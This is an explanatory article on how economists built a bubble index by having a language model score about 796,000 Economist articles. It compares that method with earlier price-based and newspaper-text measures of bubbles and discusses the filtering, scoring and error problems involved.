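# How the LBS–Cambridge bubble index used AI to read 800,000 Economist articles

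## The study and the terms needed to follow it

The LBS–Cambridge bubble index is a monthly measure of financial speculation that three economists built from the text of *The Economist*, the London weekly. They used a large language model, an AI system that can read an article and answer questions about it, to rate what journalists in the magazine's archive wrote about speculation and crashes. They then used the ratings to estimate how likely a market was to be in a bubble in any given month. The index covers some 170 years. The result that made the news in November 2026 concerned the present, particularly the shares of companies whose fortunes depend on artificial intelligence.

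The economists are Marco Grotteria, an assistant professor of finance at London Business School (LBS), and Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge. Yannelis holds the Janeway chair in financial economics and came to Cambridge in 2024, according to the university's profile *Professor Constantine Yannelis*. Their study is a working paper, which economists circulate before a journal has refereed it, and they posted it on SSRN, an online archive of such papers. It was available by 18 November 2026, when Roush (2026) told financial reporters, whose work it examines, about it in *Business journalists and bubbles*. A week later, Grotteria and Othen (2026) presented the findings to business readers on the LBS website in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*.

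The study's central result is that three statistical models disagreed about the probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026. One put it at 97%, and the other two put it at about 40%. The high figure came from a dynamic factor model, which extracts one hidden common movement from many series over time, according to Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that none of the three figures is the probability of an imminent crash. The summary of the article by Grotteria and Othen gives only the 97% figure and goes straight on to advise leaders to prepare for a crash.

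### Bubbles and crashes

A bubble is a period in which an asset's price rises far above what its future earnings can justify. A crash is a large, fast fall in prices. Either can happen without the other. The outbreak of a war can cause a crash in a market that was not overpriced, and an overpriced market can decline slowly over a decade.

If investors want a return of 5% a year on a share that pays its owner £5 a year forever, the share is worth £5 ÷ 0.05 = £100. Enthusiasm can then move the price away from that value.

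| End of year | Value of the share | Market price | Price ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | £100 | £130 | 1.3 |
| 2 | £100 | £170 | 1.7 |
| 3 | £100 | £220 | 2.2 |
| 4 | £100 | £290 | 2.9 |
| 5 | £100 | £100 | 1.0 |

Suppose the bubble begins at the end of year 1 and the crash comes just after the end of year 4. A careful investor who spots the overpricing early and sells at £130 is right about the share's value but misses out when the price then more than doubles. Someone who buys at £170, knowing the share is worth £100, and sells two years later at £290 makes 71%.

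The bubble in this example lasts 36 months, but the crash is within six months only during the last six. An observer who was certain of the bubble but knew nothing about its timing would therefore have had good reason to put the chance of a crash in the next six months at one in six. A bubble probability of 97% and a modest crash probability can both be right. A bubble can also end without a crash. If the company's earnings had tripled while the price stayed at £290, the share's value would have caught up with its price and nobody would have lost much money.

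Real episodes vary a great deal in length. Shares in the Mississippi and South Sea companies rose about tenfold within months in 1719 and 1720, then lost between 70% and 90% of their peak value over the next several months, according to an essay from the Chicago Fed, part of the US central bank. The dot-com boom was much slower. The economist Francisco Queirós dates it from October 1995 to March 2000. The Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, rose almost sixfold in that period and then fell by 77% in two years. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, more than three years before the peak.

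### Whether anyone can recognise a bubble in time

In the example, everybody knew what the share was worth. Suppose instead that its yearly payment will grow by 3% a year for ever. The standard formula divides next year's payment by the required return minus the growth rate, which gives £5 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = £250. The price of £220 at the end of year 3, which looked far too high before, is now below the share's value, and growth of about 3.3% would justify even the peak. Investors in a new technology have to guess this growth rate, and a small difference in the guess determines whether they see a bubble. Professionals with the same data do disagree. CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, an investor guide from a Shanghai business school, describes a day in October 2025 when the Bank of England warned of elevated risk in share prices and Goldman Sachs published a report in London that reached a different conclusion.

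Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics, goes further and doubts that the word "bubble" is useful. He is the economist most closely associated with the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the information investors have. Fama defines a bubble as an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable fall, and he disputes that the fall is predictable. If investors could see it coming, they would sell immediately, and the price would drop before it rose high enough to be called a bubble. When prices do collapse, the cause may simply be bad news that nobody could have had earlier. People then call the preceding rise a bubble and remember the forecaster who warned of it, but forget that forecaster's earlier false alarms and the many booms that ended quietly.

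The quarrel matters in practice because a central bank that raises interest rates to stop a bubble does real damage if there was none. In a passage of his Nobel lecture quoted by the Chicago Fed, Fama observes that the word "bubble" is now common among academics and practitioners, and that a common prescription is for regulators to lean against bubbles. He had been blunter in 2013 on *Planet Money*, an American radio podcast, where he complained that the word "drives me nuts" and challenged his colleagues to predict the next bubble. In an exchange from a later broadcast, reprinted in Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, Robin Greenwood, a professor at Harvard Business School, describes working on that challenge for years.

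Greenwood concedes that markets often get excited for good reason, so a steep rise alone is weak evidence of a bubble. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) studied sharp run-ups in the share prices of whole industries. On average, returns after a run-up were not unusually low, as Fama would expect. But the probability of a crash was substantially higher than usual, and features of the run-up, such as price volatility and the number of new shares issued, helped to distinguish the booms that crashed from those that did not. Both findings can be true because industries that escaped a crash often kept rising, which pulled the average up.

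That leaves Fama's question of why investors who recognise a bubble do not sell and so end it. One answer is that betting against a bubble is expensive, and CEIBS cites two examples. Michael Burry, the fund manager who foresaw the collapse of American subprime mortgages in 2007, had large paper losses before he was proved right. Julian Robertson, who thought technology shares overpriced in the late 1990s, closed his fund shortly before they fell. Another answer is that investors may choose to buy into a bubble they recognise, as the investor who paid £170 did. An article in Financial History (2021) describes a survey of Japanese institutional investors in 1989, at the height of that country's bubble, in which 39% were advising clients to buy shares that they expected to fall in the long run.

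*Diagnostic Bubbles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) adds a theory of how honest misjudgement could produce the same shape. It models investors who overestimate the probability of outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. Prices in the model at first respond too little to good news, because investors are still learning from one another's trades, then overshoot, and finally crash. The three phases do not appear when the investors have rational expectations. The model shows that a predictable pattern is at least coherent, though it proves nothing about any particular boom.

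On this evidence, Fama's claim about average returns holds up rather better than the stronger claim that nobody can know anything useful in advance. Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis side with Greenwood, and they too offer a probability rather than a date. Fama's objection still applies to their work in one respect, because testing a bubble index requires deciding which past episodes were bubbles, and it is hard to keep hindsight out of that decision. The researchers used 22 episodes in ten countries, from the railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish news report.

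### Asking a language model for a rating

The LBS–Cambridge study uses Economist articles rather than the market data that Greenwood and his co-authors used, so it requires a way to turn an article into a number.

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from all the pieces before it. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions, and then train it further to follow instructions. To get a rating, a researcher gives the model a single text containing the article, a question such as how strongly the article describes speculation, and a scale such as 0 to 10. The model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, including numerals, and returns a likely one. The numeral it returns is the article score. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact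 Moment* that each finance article in this study received several scores, including scores for the presence of specific financial indicators and for the intensity of speculative narratives.

A language model can detect speculation in a sentence that contains none of the words, such as "bubble" and "mania", that older methods count. Two invented sentences in the style of 1845 show the difference: "Railway shares closed a little firmer on Tuesday" and "Curates and footmen are subscribing for lines that no engineer has surveyed." A word count finds nothing in either. A language model will very probably rate the first low for speculation and the second high, because it has learned from a large amount of other text the contexts in which such sentences appear. It can also distinguish "this is a bubble" from "this is no bubble", which a word count scores the same.

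An article's score may change if a different model is used or the question is worded differently, so researchers usually compare a sample of the scores with human readers' judgements. The score also describes the article rather than the market, so a feverish article about a sound railway would still score high.

### The Economist as a source

The index therefore depends on who wrote the articles. James Wilson, a Scottish hat manufacturer, founded *The Economist* in 1843 to campaign for free trade and against the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept foreign grain out of Britain. The railway mania began soon afterwards, so the archive covers that bubble from its start, and in 1845 the paper added "Railway Monitor" to its title. It has come out weekly ever since, reporting on banks, bonds and share prices in many countries. Few other publications offer such a long run of financial journalism. Most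 of its articles carry no byline and its editors cultivate a common voice, so an article from 1866 is somewhat easier to compare with one from 1996 than it would be in a newspaper full of signed columns. The archive in the study covers 1843 to 2013, according to Techkoll, and the researchers extended the index to September 2026.

The common voice is also the weakness, because *The Economist* has one editorial outlook, liberal in the nineteenth-century sense and friendly to free markets, with a London perspective. If its editors habitually looked down on some kinds of investor, or were slow to notice trouble in distant markets, the scores will reflect that. During the British bicycle mania of 1896, the magazine described people subscribing for new shares with "no intention of holding" them if they could sell at a premium. Financial History notes that historians have since argued over how far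 such reports matched what investors were doing.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of publication can change the answer. Mai and Pukthuanthong (2021), in *Economic Narratives and Market Outcomes*, used a different technique to extract recurring themes from 7 million *New York Times* articles and 2 million from the *Wall Street Journal*. In the *Journal*, a theme about stock bubbles predicted lower market returns, whereas in the *Times*, talk of panic stood out as a predictor of higher returns. They concluded that the media fit their narratives to their readers. The bubble index uses only *The Economist*, so it cannot average out such differences.

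The researchers used the language model to pick out the articles with a substantive discussion of financial markets from an archive of roughly 796,000. The language model then scored each of these articles on several questions. Three statistical models, each weighting the scores differently, combined them over time into the bubble index and turned the index into a bubble probability for a given month. The researchers could then compare the results with the 22 episodes on their list.

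## Measuring bubbles from prices and newspapers before 2026

Before the LBS–Cambridge index, economists mostly measured bubbles by looking for price rises so steep that a collapse often followed. Other researchers were turning newspaper archives into monthly numbers for other purposes. The index combines these two lines of work.

### How often steep rises end in a crash

To test Fama's claim, Greenwood and colleagues needed a definition of a boom that anyone could have applied before knowing how it ended. They counted an industry as booming if its shares had returned at least 100% over two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. If the market had risen 40%, the industry had to have risen at least 140%. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump, such as one whose shares had fallen from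 100 to 40 and then doubled to 80.

They define a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after a boom first qualifies. They found 40 booms in American industries between 1928 and 2012, of which 21 (53%) crashed, compared with a base rate of 14% for all industries over any two years. They repeated the analysis for other countries between 1987 and 2012 and varied the size of the rise required for a boom.

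| Rise over two years | US booms | Share that crashed | Booms elsewhere | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Base rate | | 14% | | 24% |

Larger rises ended in crashes more often in both samples. But the American figure of 80% represents only 12 crashes in 15 booms, and even if the booms were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 52% and 96%. They were not independent, because software, hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment all boomed at the end of the 1990s and count as separate cases of one bubble. Greenwood and his co-authors allowed for this clustering in their statistical tests. The foreign data also help, although many of those booms belong to the same dot-com years or to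 the commodity boom of 2007.

Even a correct warning was hard to profit from. In the 21 booms that crashed, prices peaked an average of six months after the boom qualified, having risen another 30%. Software shares qualified in March 1999 and gained another 59% over the next eleven months. Two years after qualifying, they were 36% below their March 1999 price, so selling at the signal eventually proved right. The 19 booms that did not crash returned an average of 46% in the two years after they qualified.

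Greenwood and colleagues found two warning signs besides volatility and new share issues. Crashes were more common where the youngest firms had gained most and where the price rise had accelerated. Heavy trading didn't help predict crashes, because it also accompanied booms that didn't end in one, and neither did sales growth in the American data. A financial journalist would notice several of the useful signs and write about them, so a newspaper archive might contain similar information.

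### Explosive growth

A 100% threshold is arbitrary, and another group of economists preferred to test for the growth that bubble theory predicts. In the earlier example, a share worth £100 sells for £130. The extra £30 earns no dividend, so a buyer who wants a 5% annual return must expect the overpricing to grow by 5%, to £31.50 next year and £33.08 the year after. As long as such a bubble lasts, it has to grow in proportion to its own size, which economists call explosive growth.

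Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, developed a test for it. The test fits an equation to a series y, usually the ratio of share prices to dividends:

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + ψ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + ψₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

Here Δyₜ is the change in the ratio in month t, yₜ₋₁ is its level the month before, α is a constant and εₜ is random noise. The terms with ψ allow for the effect of recent changes. The key coefficient is β. If it is negative, a high ratio tends to fall back towards normal. If it is zero, the ratio wanders with no such tendency. If it is positive, the ratio grows faster the higher it gets. For example, with a β of 0.03 and the other terms at zero, the ratio rises by 3% a month and doubles in about two years. The test statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error, and a value too large to be plausibly due to chance counts as evidence of a bubble.

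Because bubbles end, the collapses in a century of data offset the booms, and the estimate of β for the whole period shows nothing unusual. An earlier version of the test dealt with this by starting from the first month and extending the sample step by step. That works for a single bubble, but once the sample contains a boom and its collapse, a later boom is harder to detect. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore vary both the start and the end of the sample and keep the largest statistic. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, they applied the method to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from January 1871 to December 2010. They report that it identified the well-known episodes of exuberance and collapse, and that the earlier version found far fewer.

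The method dates the start and end of each episode without requiring a price rise of any set size. Fama's objection still applies, because the equation cannot distinguish overpricing from well-founded expectations of faster dividend growth.

### Why the counts of bubbles disagree

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, traced share prices further back than either of the other two teams. They used a monthly index of 100 large American companies and defined a bubble as a boom followed by a fall that wipes out the entire gain. The index stood at least 50% higher than three years earlier in 394 months. Within five years, it rose at least another 50% in 144 of these cases and lost the entire gain in 50. They conclude that a large rise does not reliably signal a coming crash.

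Goetzmann and his co-authors slightly overstate their counts in their summary. They write that further booms outnumbered reversals at every threshold, but there were 30 further booms and 29 reversals after rises of 75%, and 7 further booms and 10 reversals after doublings. Neither result deserves much weight, because the three-year windows overlap. A single event such as the crash of October 1929 appears in many of them, and the 65 months in which the index had doubled may come from just a few booms. The researchers acknowledge this and advise readers to treat precise odds from such data as "anecdote, not evidence".

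Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, examined stock markets around the world since the start of the twentieth century and found that a market that had doubled had about a 10% chance of losing those gains. For markets that doubled within a single year, Goetzmann put the chance of halving at 6.9% over the next year and 17.2% over the next five years.

Much of the difference between these figures and the 53% crash rate comes from definitions. Suppose an index doubles from 100 to 200, rises to 260 and then falls to 150. Greenwood and colleagues would count the 42% fall from the peak as a crash. Goetzmann and colleagues would not count a reversal, because the index is still well above 100. A single industry is also more volatile than a whole market. When Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler applied a slightly modified version of the industry method to American data up to 2024 and to a separate set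 for 1871 to 1938, their results closely matched the original ones.

The two teams still disagree about whether a boom makes another one more likely. Goetzmann and colleagues found that after an industry's prices had doubled within a year, both a further boom and a crash were more likely than usual. They think a boom is mainly a sign that an industry's prices swing a lot in both directions. Greenwood and colleagues found no increase in the chance of a further boom. In their American data, another large rise followed 18% of doublings, compared with 20% of 50% rises, and crashes were unusually common after booms even when they took past volatility into account. The teams measured booms over different periods, so they may both be right. The disagreement matters for any bubble index because a signal that detected only volatility would not help investors predict whether prices would rise or fall.

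### Counting words

Newspapers often show what buyers believed, which price records cannot do. The simplest way to quantify newspaper text is to count the articles that contain certain words. The best-known example is the economic policy uncertainty index, which Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis published in 2016. It counts articles that mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together. Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong write in *War Discourse and Disaster Premia* (2023) that several studies have found that high values of the index precede higher market returns over long horizons.

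Quinn, Turner and Walker (2025) applied the same idea to speculation in their working paper *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019*, from the Queen's University Centre for Economic History in Belfast. They searched 1.2 million articles from the business section of *The Times* for five terms: "bubble", "mania" and any word beginning with "speculat", "gambl" or "overtrad". An article scores one point for each term it contains, however often the term appears. The index for a month is the total of these points divided by the number of words in the business section, multiplied by 10,000. A month with 50 points in 250,000 words has an index of 2.

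The index averages 1.92 in years of banking crisis and 1.31 in other years. This gap is at best weak evidence of a link, because there are only 19 crisis years and the index varies widely within both groups. On average, the index rose over the five years up to a crisis and fell slightly in the crisis year, as one would expect if speculation builds up slowly and banks suffer after it stops. Quinn, Turner and Walker do not claim that the speculation caused the crises.

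Their index peaks during the railway manias of 1836 and 1845 but misses some famous booms. It barely registers the canal mania of the 1790s or the booms in bicycle and brewery shares a century later, even though *The Economist* was describing the bicycle speculators at the time. Quinn and colleagues suggest that bicycles and brewing were too small a part of the market to show up. But the index is high in 1830 and 1831, when Britain was in turmoil over voting reform. The vocabulary of finance has also changed. "Overtrading" was in use only in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, and "bubble" has become much more common since the 1990s.

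A word can also have the wrong meaning. Quinn, Turner and Walker give the example of a journalist who reports "speculation" that a company chairman will retire early. They examined the headlines of the articles they had counted and found that nearly all the references were to speculation in the economic sense. But a headline check does not solve the problem of a sentence that uses the word in its financial sense to report that the thing has gone. Consider an invented example:

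"Speculation in tramway shares has died away, and the mania of the spring is only a memory."

The sentence contains two of the five terms, so its article would score two points, the same as an article from the height of the boom that used those two words. The index would rise even though the market was calm that month.

### From words to topics

One weakness of a simple count is that researchers must choose the words by hand. In 2017, Asaf Manela and Alan Moreira avoided this with an index of news-implied volatility, built from headlines and titles on the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* since 1890. For recent decades, option prices measure how much volatility investors expect. Manela and Moreira used a statistical procedure to find which words accompany high values of that measure, then used the same word weights to estimate expected volatility in earlier years, when no such option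 prices exist.

The method removes the need to guess which words matter. But Hirshleifer and colleagues point out that its weights cover only words that appeared in the last 20 years of the sample, so it ignores words that had fallen out of use by then. Using the published index for 1900 to 2016, they calculated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the squared index was associated with annualized market returns only 0.22 percentage points higher over the following month. The method also doesn't help with the tramway sentence, because it gives "mania" the same weight even though the sentence goes on to describe the mania as a memory.

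Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong moved from single words to topics. They applied a seeded topic model, which Mai and Pukthuanthong had also used to compare the *Times* with the *Journal*, to about 7 million *New York Times* articles from 160 years. The researchers supply a few seed words for each topic, such as "war", "conflict" and "tension" for war. The algorithm finds other words that tend to occur alongside them and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. The model had 14 topics, including pandemics, panic, stock-market bubbles and stock-market crashes, and a fifteenth for everything else.

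A topic's monthly score is its average share of that month's articles, weighted by their length. If a month had only two articles, one of 900 words that was 10% about bubbles and one of 100 words that was 60% about them, the bubble topic would score (90 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 15%. The researchers re-estimated the model every month from the previous ten years of articles, so the words in each topic could change as the language changed, and later articles could not affect earlier scores.

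The strongest result concerned war. More coverage of war predicted higher share returns, with an out-of-sample R² of 1.35%, meaning that the squared error of forecasts based on the topic was 1.35% smaller than that of forecasts that assumed the historical average return. *War Discourse and Disaster Premium* (2025), the journal version, reports the same figure. The improvement is small, but monthly returns are so hard to predict that 40 well-known predictors had an average R² of −1.01%, which is worse than assuming the historical average. The stock-market topics barely improved out-of-sample forecasts. This suggests that the amount of newspaper coverage of bubbles is a poor predictor of next month's return, though predicting that return is different from detecting a bubble.

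A topic model would probably classify the tramway sentence as one about share speculation even if the writer had avoided both "speculation" and "mania", whereas a count of those words would miss it. However, the model ignores word order, and an article about the end of a boom uses much the same vocabulary as one about its peak.

### Asking a language model what to expect

A language model takes account of word order and context. If a researcher gives it the tramway sentence and asks how much speculation there is now, it will very probably return a low number, because it processes "has died away" together with "speculation".

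*The Ghost in the Machine* (Bybee, 2023) used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to infer what people might have expected from the news of their day. Leland Bybee, then at Yale, drew 300 random *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021 and gave the model their headlines one at a time. He asked whether the news would increase or decrease some quantity, such as the S&P 500, allowed "uncertain" as an answer, and requested an explanation in fewer than 25 words. For a 1989 headline about American access to Japan's mobile phone business, the model answered that the S&P 500 would rise because American phone companies could expect new growth.

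For each period, Bybee calculated a balance by subtracting the number of "decrease" answers from the number of "increase" answers and dividing the result by the sum of the two. Asked about the S&P 500, the model answered "increase" for 15% of the headlines in the whole sample, "decrease" for 27% and "uncertain" for the rest, which gives a balance of (15 − 27) ÷ (15 + 27), or about −0.29. The balance's movement over time is what matters. It had a correlation of 0.59 with a quarterly survey of American chief financial officers and 0.35 with a monthly series from a survey of individual investors. Earlier research had found an average correlation of 0.43 among surveys of this kind, so the model resembled the surveys about as closely as they resembled one another.

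The model's answers also resembled investors' in their mistakes. They were more optimistic after shares had risen, and greater optimism tended to come before lower returns. This would be a serious defect in a forecast, but it is useful for studying bubbles because researchers want to measure such misplaced optimism. The answers may also suffer from look-ahead bias, since GPT-3.5 had learned from text written after most of the headlines.

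Bybee then studied bubbles directly, using *New York Times* articles from 1900 onwards to build a measure of economic sentiment meant to capture the errors in people's expectations. Bybee estimated how strongly each industry's share price moved with sentiment during the booms that Greenwood, Shleifer and You had identified. The link was stronger in the booms that crashed, and a simple rule based on such measures predicted about 80% of the crashes. That percentage is hard to judge without the number of false alarms, because a rule that predicted a crash after every boom would predict every crash. However, a portfolio of the booming industries that the rule classified as safe earned significantly more than a portfolio of all the booming industries, which is some reassurance.

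The source of the model's expectations is less clear. Chaudhry (2025), in slides on *The Ghost in the Machine*, proposed giving the model headlines with no economic content, such as celebrity gossip, and forcing it to choose between a rise and a fall. The answers would show what the model expects before it has any economic news. A language model's pessimism or optimism would bias every score in an index built from its answers.

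Bybee, however, had asked which way the market would go, not whether it was in a bubble. Quinn, Turner and Walker had more than two centuries of text about speculation, but a value of 2 on their index does not correspond to any particular probability of a bubble. The 53% figure from Greenwood, Shleifer and You is a probability, but of a crash rather than a bubble, and it applies only once prices have doubled. None of these studies had used a long record of financial journalism to estimate the probability that a market was in a bubble.

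## How a language model read and scored the Economist archive

The archive ends in 2013 and contains about 796,000 articles, an average of about 390 a month, or 90 in each weekly issue. Someone who spent three minutes on each article and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 20 years to read them all, and would be unlikely to apply the same standards at the end as at the beginning. A language model is much faster and can answer the same questions about every article, but it can also repeat the same mistake throughout the archive, which harms an index more than occasional errors do.

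### Which articles counted

About 468,000 articles, or 59% of the archive, passed the language model's filter for substantive discussion of financial markets, according to Wilkins. In the Victorian era The Economist was partly a trade paper for merchants and bankers, and its title from 1845 included the words "Bankers' Gazette". This may help explain why the share looks high for a magazine that also covers elections, wars and new books.

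An invented example shows why a filter is useful. Suppose a month has 400 articles, 240 of them about finance. The financial articles score an average of 3 out of 10 for speculation and the rest score zero, so the average for all 400 is 240 × 3 ÷ 400 = 1.8. Then a war breaks out, and only 120 of the next month's 400 articles are about finance. If those articles still average 3, the average for the whole month falls to 0.9. An unfiltered index would halve even though the financial coverage was as speculative as before, while a filtered index would be 3 in both months.

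Averaging only the articles that pass the filter loses useful information about the amount of financial coverage. A magazine may well print more about shares during a boom, but the extra articles don't raise the average unless they also score higher. Researchers can recover this information by recording the proportion of articles that pass the filter each month as a separate series.

Any filter also makes mistakes. If this one correctly classified 95% of the financial articles and 95% of the others, roughly 16,000 of the 468,000 articles it passed would not be financial, and it would have missed about 24,000 that were. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so a plausible total is no evidence that the filter works. People usually check a filter by reading random samples of the articles it passed and the articles it rejected.

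Mistakes on borderline subjects matter more than random ones. A 1925 article about building plots in Florida describes speculation, but a strict reader might say it doesn't discuss a financial market. The researchers' list of bubbles includes the housing boom before 2008, so the index could miss important evidence if the filter tended to drop articles about property.

### What the scores measured

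*AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, lists four kinds of language the study looked for: excessive speculation, worries about valuation, warnings from regulators and euphoria among investors. Wilkins's description separates the presence of financial indicators from the intensity of speculative narratives, which suggests that some questions had yes-or-no answers and others used a graded scale. At least one score must also have concerned crash risk, because the study reports the articles' implied probability of a major market collapse.

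Euphoria, worries about valuation and warnings from regulators are worth scoring separately because they need not rise and fall together. Euphoria describes the buyers' mood, while a worry about valuation may come from a journalist who thinks the buyers are wrong. A single scale from pessimism to optimism could give an article that reports both a middling score, the same as a neutral article about bond yields. After a crash, euphoria disappears, but regulators may issue more warnings.

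Chen, Bredin and Potì (2023), in *Bubbles Talk*, also used theories of bubbles to choose in advance which features of market narratives to measure, reasoning that those theories give investors' beliefs a central role and that narratives reflect those beliefs. This makes the scores easy to interpret, but they may miss a bubble with a feature the theories leave out. Manela and Moreira's procedure selected words from the data, so its scores are harder to interpret but can pick up features that the theories leave out.

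Separate scores also help explain why an index moved. In *Parsing the Pulse*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025) used language models to build indices of growth and inflation sentiment from press reports. They could then split each index into demand, supply and deeper structural forces. Similarly, a rise in a bubble index would mean something different if it came from euphoria rather than a series of official warnings.

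The warnings score is hard to compare across 170 years. The United States had no federal securities regulator until 1934, and Victorian Britain had no equivalent. The closest thing to a regulator's warning in 1845 might be a speech in Parliament or a rise in the Bank of England's interest rate. A low score for that year could therefore mean that officials were not worried or that nobody had the job of warning investors.

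Press accounts of the study do not name the language model or give the full list of questions, their wording or their scales. They also do not explain how the researchers combined the articles into monthly values or whether they compared the scores with human judgements.

It is also unclear whether the researchers trained the model themselves. Wilkins calls it "specially-trained", which would normally mean that they adjusted an existing model's internal numbers using examples, such as articles that people had already scored. But they may have left the model unchanged and put the questions in its instructions, which is known as prompting. Bybee used prompting, and people often loosely call that training too. The difference matters because a model trained on scored examples would tend to copy the scorers' views, while the results of prompting depend more on the exact wording of the questions.

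### From one article to one month

Consider an invented article in the style of 1910, when London had a boom in the shares of rubber plantations:

"Dealings in rubber again occupied most of the market. Companies whose trees will yield nothing for five years stand at three times their issue price, and clerks are said to be buying with borrowed money. We know of no dividend that could justify such figures. The chairman of one company told shareholders on Tuesday that the world's appetite for tyres had scarcely begun."

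The article is about a financial market, so it passes the filter. On a scale from 0 to 10, a language model might give it 8 for speculation, because people are borrowing to buy shares in companies that produce nothing yet. It might also give it 8 for valuation worries, because of the sentence about dividends, and 6 for euphoria, because of the chairman's speech and the buyers' behaviour. No official appears in it, so it scores 0 for regulatory warnings.

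Suppose the month has four other articles, with equally invented scores.

| Article | Speculation | Valuation worries | Regulatory warnings | Euphoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber shares | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Bank of England warns lenders about loans against shares | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Government bonds fall slightly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cotton mills announce dividends | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A debate on the House of Lords | filtered out | | | |
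| Month's average | 3.25 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 2.0 |

A simple average of the articles' scores gives one value per question for each month. This produces four monthly series, which a statistical model can then combine.

The simple average gives a one-paragraph note as much weight as a long essay. Hirshleifer and colleagues instead weighted their topic scores by article length. If the rubber article had 900 words and the other three financial articles had 300 each, weighting by length would raise the average for speculation from 3.25 to (8 × 900 + 4 × 300 + 1 × 300 + 0 × 300) ÷ 1,800 = 4.8. Longer articles may deserve more weight because editors give more space to what they think is important. But a regular market report that fills two pages every week would then dominate the month's average even if nothing had happened.

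Averaging also makes small booms hard to see. The 468,000 financial articles average about 230 a month, so one article that scores 8 instead of 0 raises the monthly average by only 0.03. Raising it by a full point would take about 29 such articles, or nearly seven in every issue. There could have been that many about railways in 1845, but probably not about bicycles in 1896, however intense the buying. Quinn, Turner and Walker's word count missed the bicycle boom, and an average of article scores could easily miss it too. One remedy is to measure the share of articles that score above some high level. Another is to build separate series for each industry or country.

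### Errors that averaging does not remove

The warning sign in the study is coverage whose intensity "rises well above its own history", a phrase Wilkins quotes. An error that adds half a point to every score in every month therefore does no harm. Random errors in individual articles don't matter much either. If the model's errors are independent and typically two points in either direction, the average of 230 articles is off by about 2 ÷ √230, or 0.13 points. Errors that affect many articles at once and change over time are dangerous, because in the index they look just like a change in the market.

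Old print is a likely source of such errors. To turn a Victorian newspaper into text, someone photographs the pages and runs software that recognises the letters. Faded ink and worn type make the software less accurate, so "bubble" may come out as "hubble". A word count would miss it, but a language model can usually work out the intended word from the rest of the sentence. The model is much less likely to correct a misread number. If the software reads a price of £18 as £13, the sentence may still look right, and a steep rise can disappear. The software may also run two columns together, so that a report on railway shares turns into one on wheat halfway through.

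These faults are probably more common in the oldest issues. If garbled text tends to receive low scores, the early decades will look calmer than they were. Researchers can measure the effect by having people retype a sample of old articles and scoring both versions. They can also add mistakes to clean modern articles at the rate found in the Victorian pages and see how much the scores change.

Changes in language are harder to correct for. In the 1840s, a "stag" was someone who applied for new shares to sell them immediately, and a merchant could call an ordinary purchase of corn a speculation without implying that it was reckless. Hirshleifer and colleagues let their topics change with the language, but a single language model applied to the whole archive doesn't adjust in this way. It was probably trained on far more modern than Victorian writing, so it may misread old slang or underestimate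 how serious a dry Victorian warning was.

Researchers could give the model an article's publication date and ask it to judge the text by how words were used at the time. But the date also makes it easier for the model to draw on information about later events from its training data. Removing the date reduces that risk but makes old words harder to interpret.

Journalists also write about past bubbles. References to the crash of 1929 in the *Wall Street Journal* peaked in October 1987, when share prices crashed again. If the model gives such an article a high score for speculation, the score reflects the past bubble the writer is recalling rather than the current market. The problem may be worse in later articles, because a writer in 2005 had more famous bubbles to mention than one in 1845. Asking the model only about conditions at the time of writing should reduce the error, though it won't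 help when a writer mentions 1929 because the present looks similar.

If later decades have more articles per month, their monthly averages will also be less noisy. Suppose that scores for individual articles have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and that the true average is 2.0. In months with 100 articles, chance alone will push the measured average to 2.5 or higher about 2% of the time, or two or three months in a decade. With 400 articles, this will almost never happen. False alarms would therefore cluster in the decades with the fewest articles. Bybee avoided the problem by drawing the same number of articles from every month. This makes the months comparable but discards some of the text, so other researchers prefer to keep every article and give less weight to months with few of them.

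### The wording of the question

A small change in the question put to a language model can change what its scores measure. Imagine an article from 1910 that reports heavy buying of rubber shares by first-time investors and praises their good judgement. The model should return a high number if asked how much speculation the article describes, but a low one if asked how much worry about speculation it expresses. Both questions sound reasonable for a bubble index, but the second measures the writer's opinion of what the buyers are doing, so an index built from it would depend heavily on how cautious the editors were.

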